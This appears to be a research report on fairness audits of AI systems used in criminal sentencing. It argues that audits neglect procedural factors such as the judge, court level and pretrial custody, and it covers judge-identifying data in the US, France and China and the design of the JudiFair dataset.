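Custody and legal representation affect each other. Under Chinese law, a defence lawyer can apply for a less restrictive measure, so a suspect without one may be more likely to stay in custody. The detention house must normally arrange a lawyer's visit to a suspect in custody within 48 hours, while a relative acting as defender needs official permission to see him. Researchers studying either factor must therefore account for the other. In Philadelphia, however, adjusting for whether defendants had a public defender barely changed the estimated effects of detention.

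Defendants in China may hire a lawyer, and those who cannot afford one may apply for legal aid. The authorities must arrange a lawyer for certain people who have not hired their own, including defendants who are blind or deaf and those facing life imprisonment or the death penalty. Other defendants without a lawyer can consult a duty lawyer, who gives advice and can comment on the case but does not take on the full defence.

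These rules also create selection effects. A murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer will have one appointed, while someone accused of a small theft may have no lawyer. A simple comparison of sentences could therefore make having an appointed lawyer look worse than having none, and a language model trained on the same judgments might learn that pattern.

The draft amendment would extend legal aid to suspects who face at least three years in prison and have no lawyer when prosecutors review their case. China Daily's *Draft amendment to Criminal Procedure Law boosts legal aid* (2026) reports that prosecutors "should" arrange this, but Xinhua's Chinese text has "may" (可以), which would leave the choice to them. Either way, appointed lawyers would handle more cases of medium seriousness, and associations learned from older judgments would become less reliable.

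In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer got a public defender, essentially at random, and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, found that the public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to receive a life sentence. Their expected time in prison was 24% shorter. This is good evidence that the quality of representation matters in very serious cases. But both groups had free lawyers, so the study doesn't show how hiring a lawyer affects the outcome.

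In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) used court records from a large Texas jurisdiction to compare defendants who had appointed lawyers with those who had hired their own. Defendants with appointed lawyers had worse outcomes. Many lawyers did both kinds of work, so the researchers could also compare the same lawyer in each role. Differences between the cases explained much of the gap, but the same lawyers also did worse when the court had appointed them. Relatively little of the gap came from weaker lawyers taking the appointed work. Lawyers may put less effort into appointed cases, but clients who can pay also differ from those who cannot in ways the records may not show.

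A better lawyer can win an acquittal, negotiate a lesser charge or find mitigating evidence. As with detention, a prompt that changes only the type of lawyer leaves out these effects, so any change in the model's sentence is a response to the label rather than the quality of the defence.

The evidence on defendants without lawyers is weaker than AI papers suggest. Hu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Quintanilla and others for the claim that judges may be biased against "defendants without legal representation". Elsewhere in the paper, they more accurately describe it as research on claimants who represent themselves. Claimants bring civil cases, which do not lead to sentencing. The study may be a reason to test whether the absence of a lawyer affects a model's output, but it is not evidence that human judges give longer sentences to defendants without lawyers.

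## Why audits have tested mainly the defendant's demographics

Research on human sentencing gives auditors good reason to test procedural factors, especially who the judge is and whether the defendant was in custody before trial, but few have. Most published tests of AI systems change the defendant's race, gender or another personal trait and keep everything about the court the same. The best-documented reason is that test designers took their lists of factors from discrimination law. Most of the other explanations are inferences from how the tests work, and some are weak.

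### What a dozen tests vary

Many bias tests for language models have nothing to do with courts. Hu and colleagues list several. Winogender and GAP (both 2018) test for gender bias in how a model interprets pronouns, the Equity Evaluation Corpus (2018) covers gender and race, and PANDA (2022) covers gender, race and age. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has 58,492 questions about nine kinds of trait. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the older person has relied on a stereotype.

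Courtroom tests sometimes also vary the facts of the case. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) simulated a sexual assault trial and varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations, and the accuser's delay in reporting. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal and varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* tested whether sentences from six models differed with the defendant's sexual orientation. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) described the same embezzler as a doctor or a receptionist to study the effect of prestige, among other changes.

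Two projects also look at the people or institutions that decide cases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views and backgrounds. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models predict outcomes better for some groups of cases than others, including some groups that depend on the court.

| Test | What it varies or compares | Procedural factors |
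|---|---|---|
| Winogender | Gender | 0 |
| GAP | Gender | 0 |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Gender, race | 0 |
| PANDA | Gender, race or ethnicity, age | 0 |
| BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues | Age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status, sexual orientation | 0 |
| COMPAS analysis, by Angwin and colleagues | Defendant's race | 0 |
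| FairLex, by Chalkidis and colleagues | Gender and age of a party, state accused, type of respondent, direction of the decision, language, region, legal area | 3 or 4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Defendant's race and status, number of allegations, delay in reporting | 0 |
| *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* | Defendant's sexual orientation, offence, prompt, jurisdiction | 0 |
| Posner and Saran | Sympathy for the defendant, precedent | 0 |
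| Liu | Whether a person was a victim, company's prestige, defendant's occupation, expert witness's university | 0 or 1 |
| Wu | Defendant's background and statement, juror's profile | 1 |

Nine of the twelve tests have no procedural factors, and the other three have four to six combined. JudiFair has 40. The twelve are well-known or recent tests, not a random sample, so the count shows that the pattern exists but can't measure it precisely.

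It is unclear whether the university of Liu's expert witness counts as a procedural extra-legal factor. It seems procedural because the expert takes part in the trial, not the crime. But a court may lawfully give more weight to a better-qualified expert, and a university's name is weak evidence of qualifications. The jurisdictions in *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* don't count as a procedural factor, because changing the jurisdiction can change the applicable law.

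FairLex is the most important exception. Three of its attributes concern the court or the proceedings: the language of a Swiss Federal Supreme Court decision, the Swiss region where the case began, and the region of the Chinese court that passed sentence. Chalkidis and colleagues based a fourth attribute, legal area, on the chamber that heard the Swiss case, but it mostly separates kinds of legal problem. They also describe an earlier study by Wang and others of Chinese criminal cases, which compared models across court regions as well as genders. Hu and colleagues' complaint that earlier work overlooked procedure is therefore slightly exaggerated.

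Even so, FairLex can't show whether the court's region affects the sentence a model predicts. Only its Chinese data cover prison terms, and for those it compares how accurately a model predicts them in each region. A model could be less accurate for one region without being harsher there. An auditor would have to change the region in the office thief's case record to find out whether the model would predict a longer term for him.

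Some audits outside the law also focus on demographics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presented each medical case under eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. That design can't show whether the type of hospital or the doctor's age would change the treatment. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage by submitting applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

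### Discrimination law protects the person judged

Parrish and colleagues explicitly based most of BBQ's nine categories on the list of protected traits kept by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law. That law forbids an employer to reject an applicant because of her age, but it doesn't entitle her to a younger interviewer. The list therefore describes the person affected by a decision, and so does a benchmark built from it.

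Other projects then reused the list. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a general test suite, uses BBQ to test for bias. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) adapts it for Spain and mentions versions in Korean, Dutch and Turkish. The Korean team added categories to suit local stereotypes, but they still started from a list that an American agency drew up for employers.

Courtroom tests draw on the same body of law. Chalkidis and colleagues cite the EU's ban on treating someone less favourably on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin or religion. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* recommends that legal audits compare outcomes "across protected attributes". The two extra months the second judge gave the man in the office theft had nothing to do with his traits, so an audit limited to protected attributes would not test for the difference.

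The law can't be the whole explanation, because BBQ goes beyond it. BBQ includes socio-economic status, which is not on the Commission's list, and widens physical appearance to cover traits such as weight. Both additions are still traits of a person. Parrish and colleagues wanted to measure harmful stereotypes, and most familiar stereotypes are about groups of people. There may be few stereotypes about intermediate courts to measure. This is an inference, but it would explain why Parrish and colleagues added no procedural factors when they extended the legal list.

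### What AI law requires an audit to examine

The EU's AI Act treats some AI systems as high-risk, including those that help a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text of the Act's rules on data, requires the data for these systems to be examined for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, that have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law.

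Only the last of these is tied to protected traits. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* lists both the right to a fair trial and non-discrimination as fundamental rights. An auditor could therefore argue that the duty covers a model that adds months to a sentence because of the judge's age. That is plausible, but the Act does not name judges' traits, court level or detention as things to examine.

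Other parts of the Act direct attention to the defendant. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for suitable data about the people "in relation to whom the high-risk AI system is intended to be used". van Bekkum (2024) explains that Article 10(5) lets providers, the companies that supply AI systems, collect sensitive personal data to find and correct bias and so prevent discrimination. Auditors need that kind of permission to study ethnicity or religion but not court level, so the provision removes an obstacle mainly for tests of demographic traits.

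Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, the permission to process sensitive data now also covers deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems, and providers of systems that are not high-risk. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A court that uses a model could therefore rely on this permission for its own audit if it meets the strict safeguards.

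The duty to examine bias does not yet apply to AI systems used in courts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of high-risk systems. The technical standards are also late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Auditors therefore lack a complete set of official standards that specify which factors a bias test must include.

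American rules on related decisions name demographic traits more directly. Since 2020, California has required agencies that use pretrial risk scores to check them for bias based on gender, race or ethnicity. The federal First Step Act of 2018 requires a yearly review of the risk tool for federal prisoners, including a search for disparities between demographic groups. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that requires bias audits of hiring software by sex and by race or ethnicity. None of these rules governs sentence length, and the bias checks they require all concern the person the tool assesses.

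Most of the benchmarks in the table that are unrelated to courts date from 2018 to 2022, before any of the AI Act applied. The Act therefore can't have caused their choice of factors, though it may lead future auditors to make the same choice.

### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin and colleagues' 2016 investigation of COMPAS for the news organisation ProPublica gave later researchers a question and a dataset. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists collected records of people who were arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014 and assessed with COMPAS. The tool gives a score from 1 to 10, and *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) explains that ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

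The journalists then compared those predictions with who reoffended over two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a score of 5 or more, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) cites the ProPublica result and treats race, sex and age as protected attributes in the same data.

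*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* credits the investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the data extremely useful for drawing attention to the subject. The investigation may also have led researchers to look only at the defendant, an inference that the contents of the dataset support. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) lists the features as earlier felonies, the degree of the charge, age, race and gender, all of which describe the defendant or the accusation. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* adds that the data don't clearly show who was in custody before trial, so they are a poor source for studying even that well-known procedural factor.

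Leaving out the judge made sense in audits of COMPAS, whose inputs all concern the defendant. The omission matters more for a language model that is given a whole case file, which may name the court, the judge and the measures taken before trial. Researchers who reused the COMPAS audit approach for such models would have missed these inputs.

There is direct evidence that researchers kept using the dataset partly out of habit. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found a processing error that had left too many reoffenders in the two-year data, and noted that other researchers had used the files as provided. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges further criticisms by Bao and others, including bias in the record of who reoffended, but uses the data anyway so that readers can compare its results with those of an earlier paper. This choice is reasonable for one study, but when many researchers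 make it, the field keeps testing the same few traits.

Later work also drew on datasets other than COMPAS. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of the Adult Census Income dataset, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, and researchers use them to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Neither the census data nor the credit data involve a judge whose influence could be tested. Researchers therefore focus on personal traits partly because each row in their tables is a person, and they would probably have done so without the COMPAS dispute.

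### Group fairness measures

A group fairness measure compares how a system treats two or more groups. ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning the share of people who had received a high score among those who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races. Both sides could be right, as this invented example of 200 people shows.

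| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffended | 36 | 12 |
| High score, did not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| Low score, reoffended | 14 | 8 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 26 | 72 |

In both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffended, so the score is equally reliable in Northpointe's sense. But among people who did not reoffend, 24 of 50 in group A (48%) had a high score, compared with 8 of 80 in group B (10%). The two measures conflict because half of group A reoffended, but only a fifth of group B did. When reoffending rates differ like this, an imperfect score generally can't be equal across groups on both measures.

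Mathematically, fairness measures can compare any sets of cases, so the neglect of procedure can't be explained by saying that they apply only to the people affected by a decision. For example, the false positive rate for group A is the probability of a high score given no reoffence and membership of A, and A could be all the cases from one court. FairLex compares court regions in this way, using a model's accuracy instead of its false positive rate.

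The same is true of the software. Xue and colleagues describe Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and FairPy as covering a much narrower set of attributes than JustEva. Aequitas and Fairlearn are narrow largely because of how people use them. Both calculate differences between whatever groups the user supplies, so an auditor with the court's name for each case can enter it where others enter race.

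Group measures make some procedural factors harder to test because they can split the cases into many small groups. If an auditor has 400 cases from a courthouse with 20 judges, splitting them by gender might give two groups of 200, but splitting them by judge gives 20 groups of 20, and the differences between such small groups would be mostly due to chance. Missing data on judges is another cause of the focus on demographics. Group measures don't rule out any procedural test, and the claim that they led auditors away from procedural factors is an inference.

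### Human sentences as the correct answer

Accuracy audits usually treat past judgments as the correct answers. Each judgment reflects both the crime and the judge, but the dataset records it as a single number.

The Chinese data in FairLex measure crime severity by the length of the prison sentence, in six bands: none, up to 12 months, up to 36, up to 60, up to 120, and over 120. If one judge would give a thief 11 months and a stricter colleague would give 13, the same theft falls in a higher severity band when the colleague gets the case. Chalkidis and colleagues describe sentence length as an approximation of severity, but a model trained on this measure cannot separate severity from sentence length.

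An audit that compares demographic groups can easily miss differences between judges. Suppose two judges each sentence 100 thefts like the one from the office, one always giving eight months and the other ten. A model given the facts but not the judge's identity will minimize squared error, the usual measure, by predicting nine months for everyone, so it will be one month off in every case. An auditor who compares male and female defendants will find equal errors and no sign of a problem.

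Sorting the cases by judge might not help either, because JudiFair's measure of imbalanced inaccuracy uses the absolute size of the error, which is one month for both judges. The auditor would have to keep the sign of each error to see that the model is too harsh by the lenient judge's standards and too lenient by the strict judge's. If the strict judge's cases all come from a court named in the text, the model could learn to predict ten months there, matching that judge's sentences. Its error on those cases would fall to zero, and an accuracy audit would count the copied severity as an improvement.

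The use of human sentences as labels is well documented. Hu and colleagues report that CAIL2018, a collection of more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases, is annotated only with the relevant law, the charge and the prison term. An auditor who relied on those annotations could not sort the cases by judge, court level or compulsory measure. It is less certain that this explains auditors' choices. Human labels help explain why accuracy audits rarely test procedural factors, but not why counterfactual audits rarely do, because a counterfactual test needs no correct answer. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* compares models' sentences with each other, and a test of court level could do the same. It covers several offences, prompts and jurisdictions, but only to see whether they alter the gap between heterosexual and LGBTQ defendants.

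### Judge differences as a research tool

Researchers who study courts often use differences between judges to measure something else. Green and Winik (2010), for example, used the random assignment of judges to estimate how prison and probation affect reoffending. Their data covered 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in the District of Columbia in 2002 and 2003. The bail studies in New York and Philadelphia use the same method.

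This may have made judge effects seem like a useful accident instead of a problem to audit, though the evidence for that is thin. Economists and criminologists did most of this research, while computer scientists designed most of the benchmarks, and no benchmark in the table cites these studies as a reason for leaving judges out. The studies also publicise how much judges differ, which should have encouraged auditors to test for those differences.

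The two fields have begun to overlap. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reuses Green and Winik's data, with the assigned judge as the treatment and a new arrest within four years as the outcome. Its purpose is to show that language models can make statistical estimates more precise, so it is not a fairness audit. But an auditor could use the same design to study how much a defendant's result depends on the judge.

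### The assumption that a machine has no judge

Some researchers hoped that replacing judges with a model would remove the differences between judges. Posner and Saran write that they first thought AI might provide cheap and tireless adjudicators without ideological biases or "careerist instincts". Sun and colleagues expected models to be more consistent than human jurors because models "lack the intrinsic variability inherent to human decision-makers". If a court always consults the same model, asking which judge the defendant got seems pointless.

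These statements document the belief, but they don't show that the researchers chose which factors to test because of it. A simpler reason may be that both teams were repeating experiments on people. Posner and Saran followed an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 US federal judges decided the war crimes appeal. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges but not GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues repeated a 2023 mock jury experiment by Fraser and others. In such experiments the participants are the judges or jurors, so the researcher can edit the case but can't change a participant's age. The list of factors stayed the same when a model replaced the participants. This explanation is also an inference, and it leaves some of the gap unexplained, since an experimenter could easily have changed the level of the court or said that the defendant was in custody.

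The assumption is also mistaken for many uses of AI. A court may consult a single model, but the case file describes a judge, a court and the steps taken before trial, and any of these can affect the model's output. Wu's experiment shows that a description of the decision-maker can matter, since models playing conservative jurors convicted defendants of more serious charges than the same models playing liberal ones. Wu had to generate the jurors' profiles with another model because public records omit such details for privacy and safety.

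That result is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because Wu told each model to play a particular juror. A harsher verdict from a conservative profile may only mean that the model followed its instructions. A court would have no reason to include such an instruction in its software. JudiFair is closer to real use because it puts the judge's traits in the case record, where they should make no difference.

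### The case for starting with the defendant

Auditors have good reasons to test defendants' traits first. Discrimination by race or sex is unlawful in most settings. Small disadvantages from a personal trait can also accumulate over many encounters with the police, courts and employers, while bad luck with one judge usually doesn't.

Results on these traits are also easier to interpret. If a model gives a Black defendant two more months than a white defendant for the same theft, no lawful reason could explain the difference. If the model gives two more months when the case is in an intermediate court, it may have inferred that the case is more serious than described, because serious cases normally go there.

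Recent tests show that demographic traits still need auditing. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants, and none of the models' explanations mentioned sexual orientation. Sun and colleagues found a bias against white defendants, as Fraser and others had found among human jurors. Both results run against the usual expectation that minorities fare worse, so an auditor can't assume that developers' efforts to reduce bias have eliminated it, or even that the remaining bias has a predictable direction.

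These arguments concern which factors to test first, but they don't justify leaving procedural factors out. Some demographic disparities arise through procedure, as when Black defendants in England choose the Crown Court more often. The JudiFair tests found significant bias on procedural factors as well as substantive ones. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and triage, none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the models favoured candidates listed first by as much as any demographic effect in the study. Listing order is part of how the question is presented, much like the order in which a court hears its cases, and an audit that varied only names would have missed its effect.

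Cost is the strongest practical reason for prioritizing some factors over others. JudiFair has 177,100 case texts (1,100 documents times 161 label values), so a full run on a large model is expensive. A factor with two values needs only 2,200 queries, so an auditor with a budget of 10,000 queries could test four such factors on every document, for example the defendant's gender, ethnicity, employment and pretrial custody.

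## Restrictions on data that identify judges

To compare a model's sentences with the differences between real judges, an auditor needs those judges' sentences and a way to tell which ones came from the same judge. Courts have this information but often withhold it. US federal agencies publish detailed sentencing data without judges' names. France publishes court decisions but makes it a crime to use judges' names to compare how they decide. Chinese courts put most criminal judgments online from 2014, then sharply reduced publication after 2020.

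### Restoring names to US federal data

The U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes a record for each person sentenced in federal court, with the offence, the sentence and the defendant's demographic traits. The record does not identify the judge. Ciocanel, Topaz and colleagues (2020), in *JUSTFAIR*, restored the missing names by combining public sources, and released the result as a free database. They worked in three steps:

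1. **Find the docket number.** The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, publishes a separate file that includes the court's number for each case. The team looked for a record there with the same district, month, year, prison term, probation and fine. They accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted and the two records shared an offence code.
2. **Find the judge's initials.** They looked up the docket number in PACER, the federal courts' online records system. Most districts add the judge's initials to the case title, so a Maine case ending in "DBH" belongs to Judge David Brock Hornby.
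3. **Turn the initials into a name.** They compared the initials with lists of the district's judges from Wikipedia and the Federal Judicial Center, and checked that the judge was in office in the year of the sentence.

| Stage | Records | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Commission records, fiscal years 2002 to 2018 | 1,265,688 | 100% |
| Matched to a docket number | 860,220 | 68% |
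| Linked to a judge's initials | 809,405 | 64% |
| Linked to a named judge | 595,850 | 47% |

The linked cases are not a random half of the total. Seven districts are missing, including Northern Illinois, which covers Chicago, and Southern Texas. The first step also drops cases with common sentences more often than cases with unusual ones. If two defendants in a district are sentenced in the same month and each gets 60 months with no fine or probation, the team cannot tell their records apart and drops both. The linked data would therefore omit more cases from a judge who favours round numbers such as 60 than from one who often chooses 57 or 63.

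To check the judges' names, the team drew 400 records from a free archive of judicial opinions and found 157 of the cases in JUSTFAIR. The database had the right judge for 154 (98%). In all three errors, another judge had become involved after the sentencing. For example, Judge Richard Holwell sentenced Raj Rajaratnam for securities fraud, but JUSTFAIR listed the sentencing judge as Loretta Preska, who handled only later proceedings. The team corrected these three cases by hand, but similar errors elsewhere could attribute a judge's sentences to a colleague who later took over the cases.

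The 98% figure also measures only whether JUSTFAIR had the right judge for a given docket. The check could not detect a sentence that the first step had linked to the wrong docket. Requiring a shared offence code makes such mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

*Presidential Appointments, Sentencing Discretion, and Ethnoracial Disparities in U.S. Federal Courts* later reconstructed judges' identities for more than 137,000 sentences from 2018 to 2023. Its dataset is the first to include judges appointed by Donald Trump, who were the least likely to grant leniency to defendants of any racial or ethnic group. For an auditor who wants a recent human baseline, it is a better starting point than JUSTFAIR, which ends in 2018.

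TRAC is the main alternative source of judge-level data. It has spent decades assembling records from courts, prosecutors and other agencies, partly through freedom-of-information requests. TRAC's *Judge-by-Judge Sentencing for 315,702 Federal Offenders, 2015-2019* announced reports on 916 judges. Yang's studies of federal judges used TRAC data, but a usage agreement governs the full dataset. Ciocanel and colleagues presume that this is why those studies do not name judges or release their linked records. An auditor who uses the full dataset may get good data but be unable to share it for others to check.

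State data may be easier to use. *Extra-Legal Contextual Factors, Judge Demographic Characteristics, and the Sentencing of Drug Crimes* used records from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission for 2014 to 2019 to study how sentences varied with judges' traits.

### The French ban

In March 2019 France passed a law that made court decisions free online but restricted their use. Article 33 forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their actual or alleged ...". This translation is from *Legal tech, in view of the French judicial “analytics ban”* (Triet, 2019). ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty* omits "comparing", the word most relevant to research on differences between judges. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Artificial Lawyer, which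 reported the ban in *France Bans Judge Analytics, 5 Years In Prison For Rule Breakers* (2019), believed it was the first of its kind in the world.

The official reason, set out in a report attached to the law, was that profiling judges would undermine the proper functioning of justice. Legal Futures' *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”* adds, as background, that judges had reportedly been alarmed by public data suggesting that some of them routinely rejected asylum applications. If those judges were hearing comparable cases, the data had exposed the kind of disparity that an audit of human decisions should find. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions* gives the aim as limiting forum-shopping, in which litigants try to get their case before a favourable judge. Forum-shopping is less of a concern in criminal courts that assign cases at random,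 though prosecutors who know a judge's record can still adjust the charges.

Article 33 covers effects as well as purposes, so an auditor who compares named French judges only to establish a baseline could still break the law. Replacing the names with codes might not help, since someone has to use the names to assign the codes. Comparing whole courts seems safer, unless a court has so few judges that its average reveals how one of them decides. Changing a fictional judge's age in a prompt appears to fall outside the ban because it uses no real judge's identity.

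### What Chinese courts publish

In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court required courts to put most of their final decisions on a national website, China Judgments Online. The exceptions include cases involving state secrets, family cases and any other cases "not suitable for publication". The rules set no penalty for courts that fail to publish. *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern and colleagues, 2023) reports that courts published about 67% of first-instance criminal cases between 2014 and 2017, and that the rate varied widely between courts.

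Liebman and colleagues also counted how many criminal judgments from each year were on the site in October 2023:

| Year of decision | Criminal judgments available |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 868,283 |
| 2016 | 1,493,278 |
| 2019 | 1,484,669 |
| 2020 | 1,260,172 |
| 2021 | 634,977 |
| 2022 | 177,350 |

The number for 2022 is 88% lower than for 2019. This fall is too large to be explained by courts sometimes posting judgments months late. The Supreme People's Court also removed judgments that were already public, including death sentences and state security cases. Liebman and colleagues found that a few sensitive cases could lead to the removal of every case involving the same type of crime, most of them routine. They suggest several overlapping motives, including the courts' image at home and abroad, relations with other state bodies and fear of copycat crimes. Other commentators point to new privacy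 and data security laws.

Missing judgments can distort a comparison between judges. Suppose two judges each sentence 100 people to an average of 12 months, and each gives ten of them 60 months. If one judge's court withholds those ten serious cases, that judge's published average falls below seven months, while the other's stays at 12. The first judge then looks far more lenient, although the two sentenced alike.

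Publication has since partly recovered. Courts put almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, 13.3% more than the year before (Zhu, 2026, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*). An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) puts the annual total at 19.2 million in 2020 and about 5.1 million in 2023. These totals cover all kinds of case, so they do not show how far publication of criminal judgments has recovered. The drop in publication in the early 2020s coincided with the sharp fall in pretrial detention, so an audit baseline built mostly from older judgments would reflect courts in which pretrial detention was much more common.

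A Chinese judgment normally lists the judges, their assistants and the clerk. It doesn't give the judges' age or gender, so Xia and colleagues had to estimate gender. Criminal judgments usually also name the defence lawyer and give the dates of detention and arrest. But courts do not publish the filings, hearing transcripts or evidence. A researcher can therefore see that prosecutors approved an arrest, but not what persuaded them.

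Caixin reported that by January 2026 many Chinese courts were replacing judges' names in published judgments with "XXX" and removing case numbers, until the Supreme People's Court ordered them to stop. Some commercial databases had begun removing the names of judges and courts several years earlier, according to Liebman and colleagues. An auditor should therefore check whether a dataset's copies of judgments include judges' names, because a model trained only on copies without them could not have learned to associate particular sentences with a named judge.

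### Arguments over naming judges

A judge who expects to be ranked publicly may move towards the average, even in a case that calls for an unusual sentence. Criminal Legal News' *Powerful New Tool Reveals Federal Sentencing Problems* reports that JUSTFAIR's creators accept that publicity might lead judges to change their sentences just to look unbiased. For instance, a judge who is too harsh on Black defendants could look unbiased by becoming too harsh on white defendants as well. The researchers still think scrutiny is more likely to make sentencing fairer than to produce this false consistency, but this is their judgment, not a measured result.

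Named data could also expose individual judges to threats or harassment. This risk is a stronger reason not to publish a list of the most lenient judges than to withhold the data from researchers. In most US federal districts, the judge's initials already appear on the docket, so omitting names from the sentencing file does little to protect a judge from someone determined to find them.

Statistics can also damage a judge's reputation unfairly. Topaz reported that more than 30 federal judges showed statistically significant differences in how they sentenced defendants of different races. If a researcher tested 600 judges at the usual 5% threshold, about 30 would show significant differences by chance even if none of them discriminated. Anyone who publishes names therefore has to correct for the number of judges tested. TRAC's *Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices* adds that a few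 numbers cannot sum up a judge's sentencing.

The main argument for publishing judges' names is accountability. In *Judicial justice must stand in full light of transparency*, a column in the state-owned China Daily, Cao (2026) argues that a judge's signature is a responsibility towards the parties and the public, and that anonymous rulings create suspicion where courts need trust. Publicity may also pressure judges to treat defendants of different races equally, and defendants can hardly complain about a pattern of unequal treatment if they cannot see it.

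Research mostly does not require judges' names. To measure inter-judge disparity, an auditor has to know which sentences came from the same judge, but not who that judge is. The U.S. Sentencing Commission could meet this need by giving each judge a random code. That would be more accurate than the current arrangement, in which outsiders can recover about half the names and sometimes attribute a sentence to the wrong judge. Codes would not satisfy people who want to hold a particular judge to account, but an audit of software does not need to do that.

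### Working without names

The easiest substitute for comparing judges is to compare courts. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (Topaz, Ning and colleagues, 2023), for example, studied racial disparities by judicial district, which the public data do identify. But a court's average hides differences between its judges. If two judges hear equal numbers of cases and average 8 and 16 months, their court has the same average as one where both judges average 12. The spread of individual sentences doesn't reveal these differences either, because most of it comes from the cases, and researchers can't separate out the judges' share without judge codes.

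Confidential access is better where the court commissioning the audit will cooperate. The court can replace each judge's name with a random code and supply the courthouse, the date, the legal facts and the sentence. If the auditor also wants to study judges' traits, the court can add gender and an age band before removing the names, though this would still identify the only woman in a small courthouse. The court can also run the auditor's program on its own computers and return only the overall spread between judges. A Chinese court could draw on more than the public website, since a leaked 2023 document required courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database, according to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*. The auditor can make a confidential result easier to trust by publishing the program and asking a second team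 with access to repeat the analysis.

An auditor who cannot get judge-level data can still vary the description of the judge in counterfactual prompts. This would show whether the description changes the model's output, but not whether that change is larger or smaller than the differences between real judges' sentences.

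## Building and analysing a test of procedural factors

JudiFair, the dataset by Hu and colleagues, provides the most detailed counterfactual test of procedural factors. Their statistical method is mostly sound, but several of the statements they insert into case files are odd or can contradict the rest of the file. An auditor who reuses the design should rewrite the prompts, especially those for court level and detention.

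### From judgments to prompts

The judgments come from *LEEC*, which merged two earlier Chinese collections, one made for finding similar cases and the other for identifying events in legal texts. Removing duplicates left 17,231 criminal judgments from the past two decades. The LEEC team held back 1,400 for future tests and published the rest. The team's labels draw on 178 quantitative studies from Chinese law journals, most about what influences sentences. For the published version, *LEEC for Judicial Fairness* (2024), the team also interviewed legal professionals.

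Law students labelled the judgments using a 155-page guide. In 4,182 judgments they marked the words that reveal each label, and in the others they recorded only the label's value. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good enough for research, but some labels will be wrong.

Hu and colleagues then built JudiFair in five steps:

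1. They drew 1,100 judgments at random.
2. For each label, they looked for the passage that states its current value, which they call the trigger sentence. Software searched for an exact match first. If there was none, a language model searched by meaning and experts reviewed the result.
3. They wrote a matching statement for every value of the label, such as "Case is heard by primary people's court". For facts that judgments don't record, they had to supply the statement themselves.
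4. They submitted every version as a separate query, so that the model could not compare them.
5. They dropped offences for which the law makes the factor relevant.

The advertised total of 177,100 case versions doesn't allow for the last step, so some tests use fewer than 1,100 judgments.

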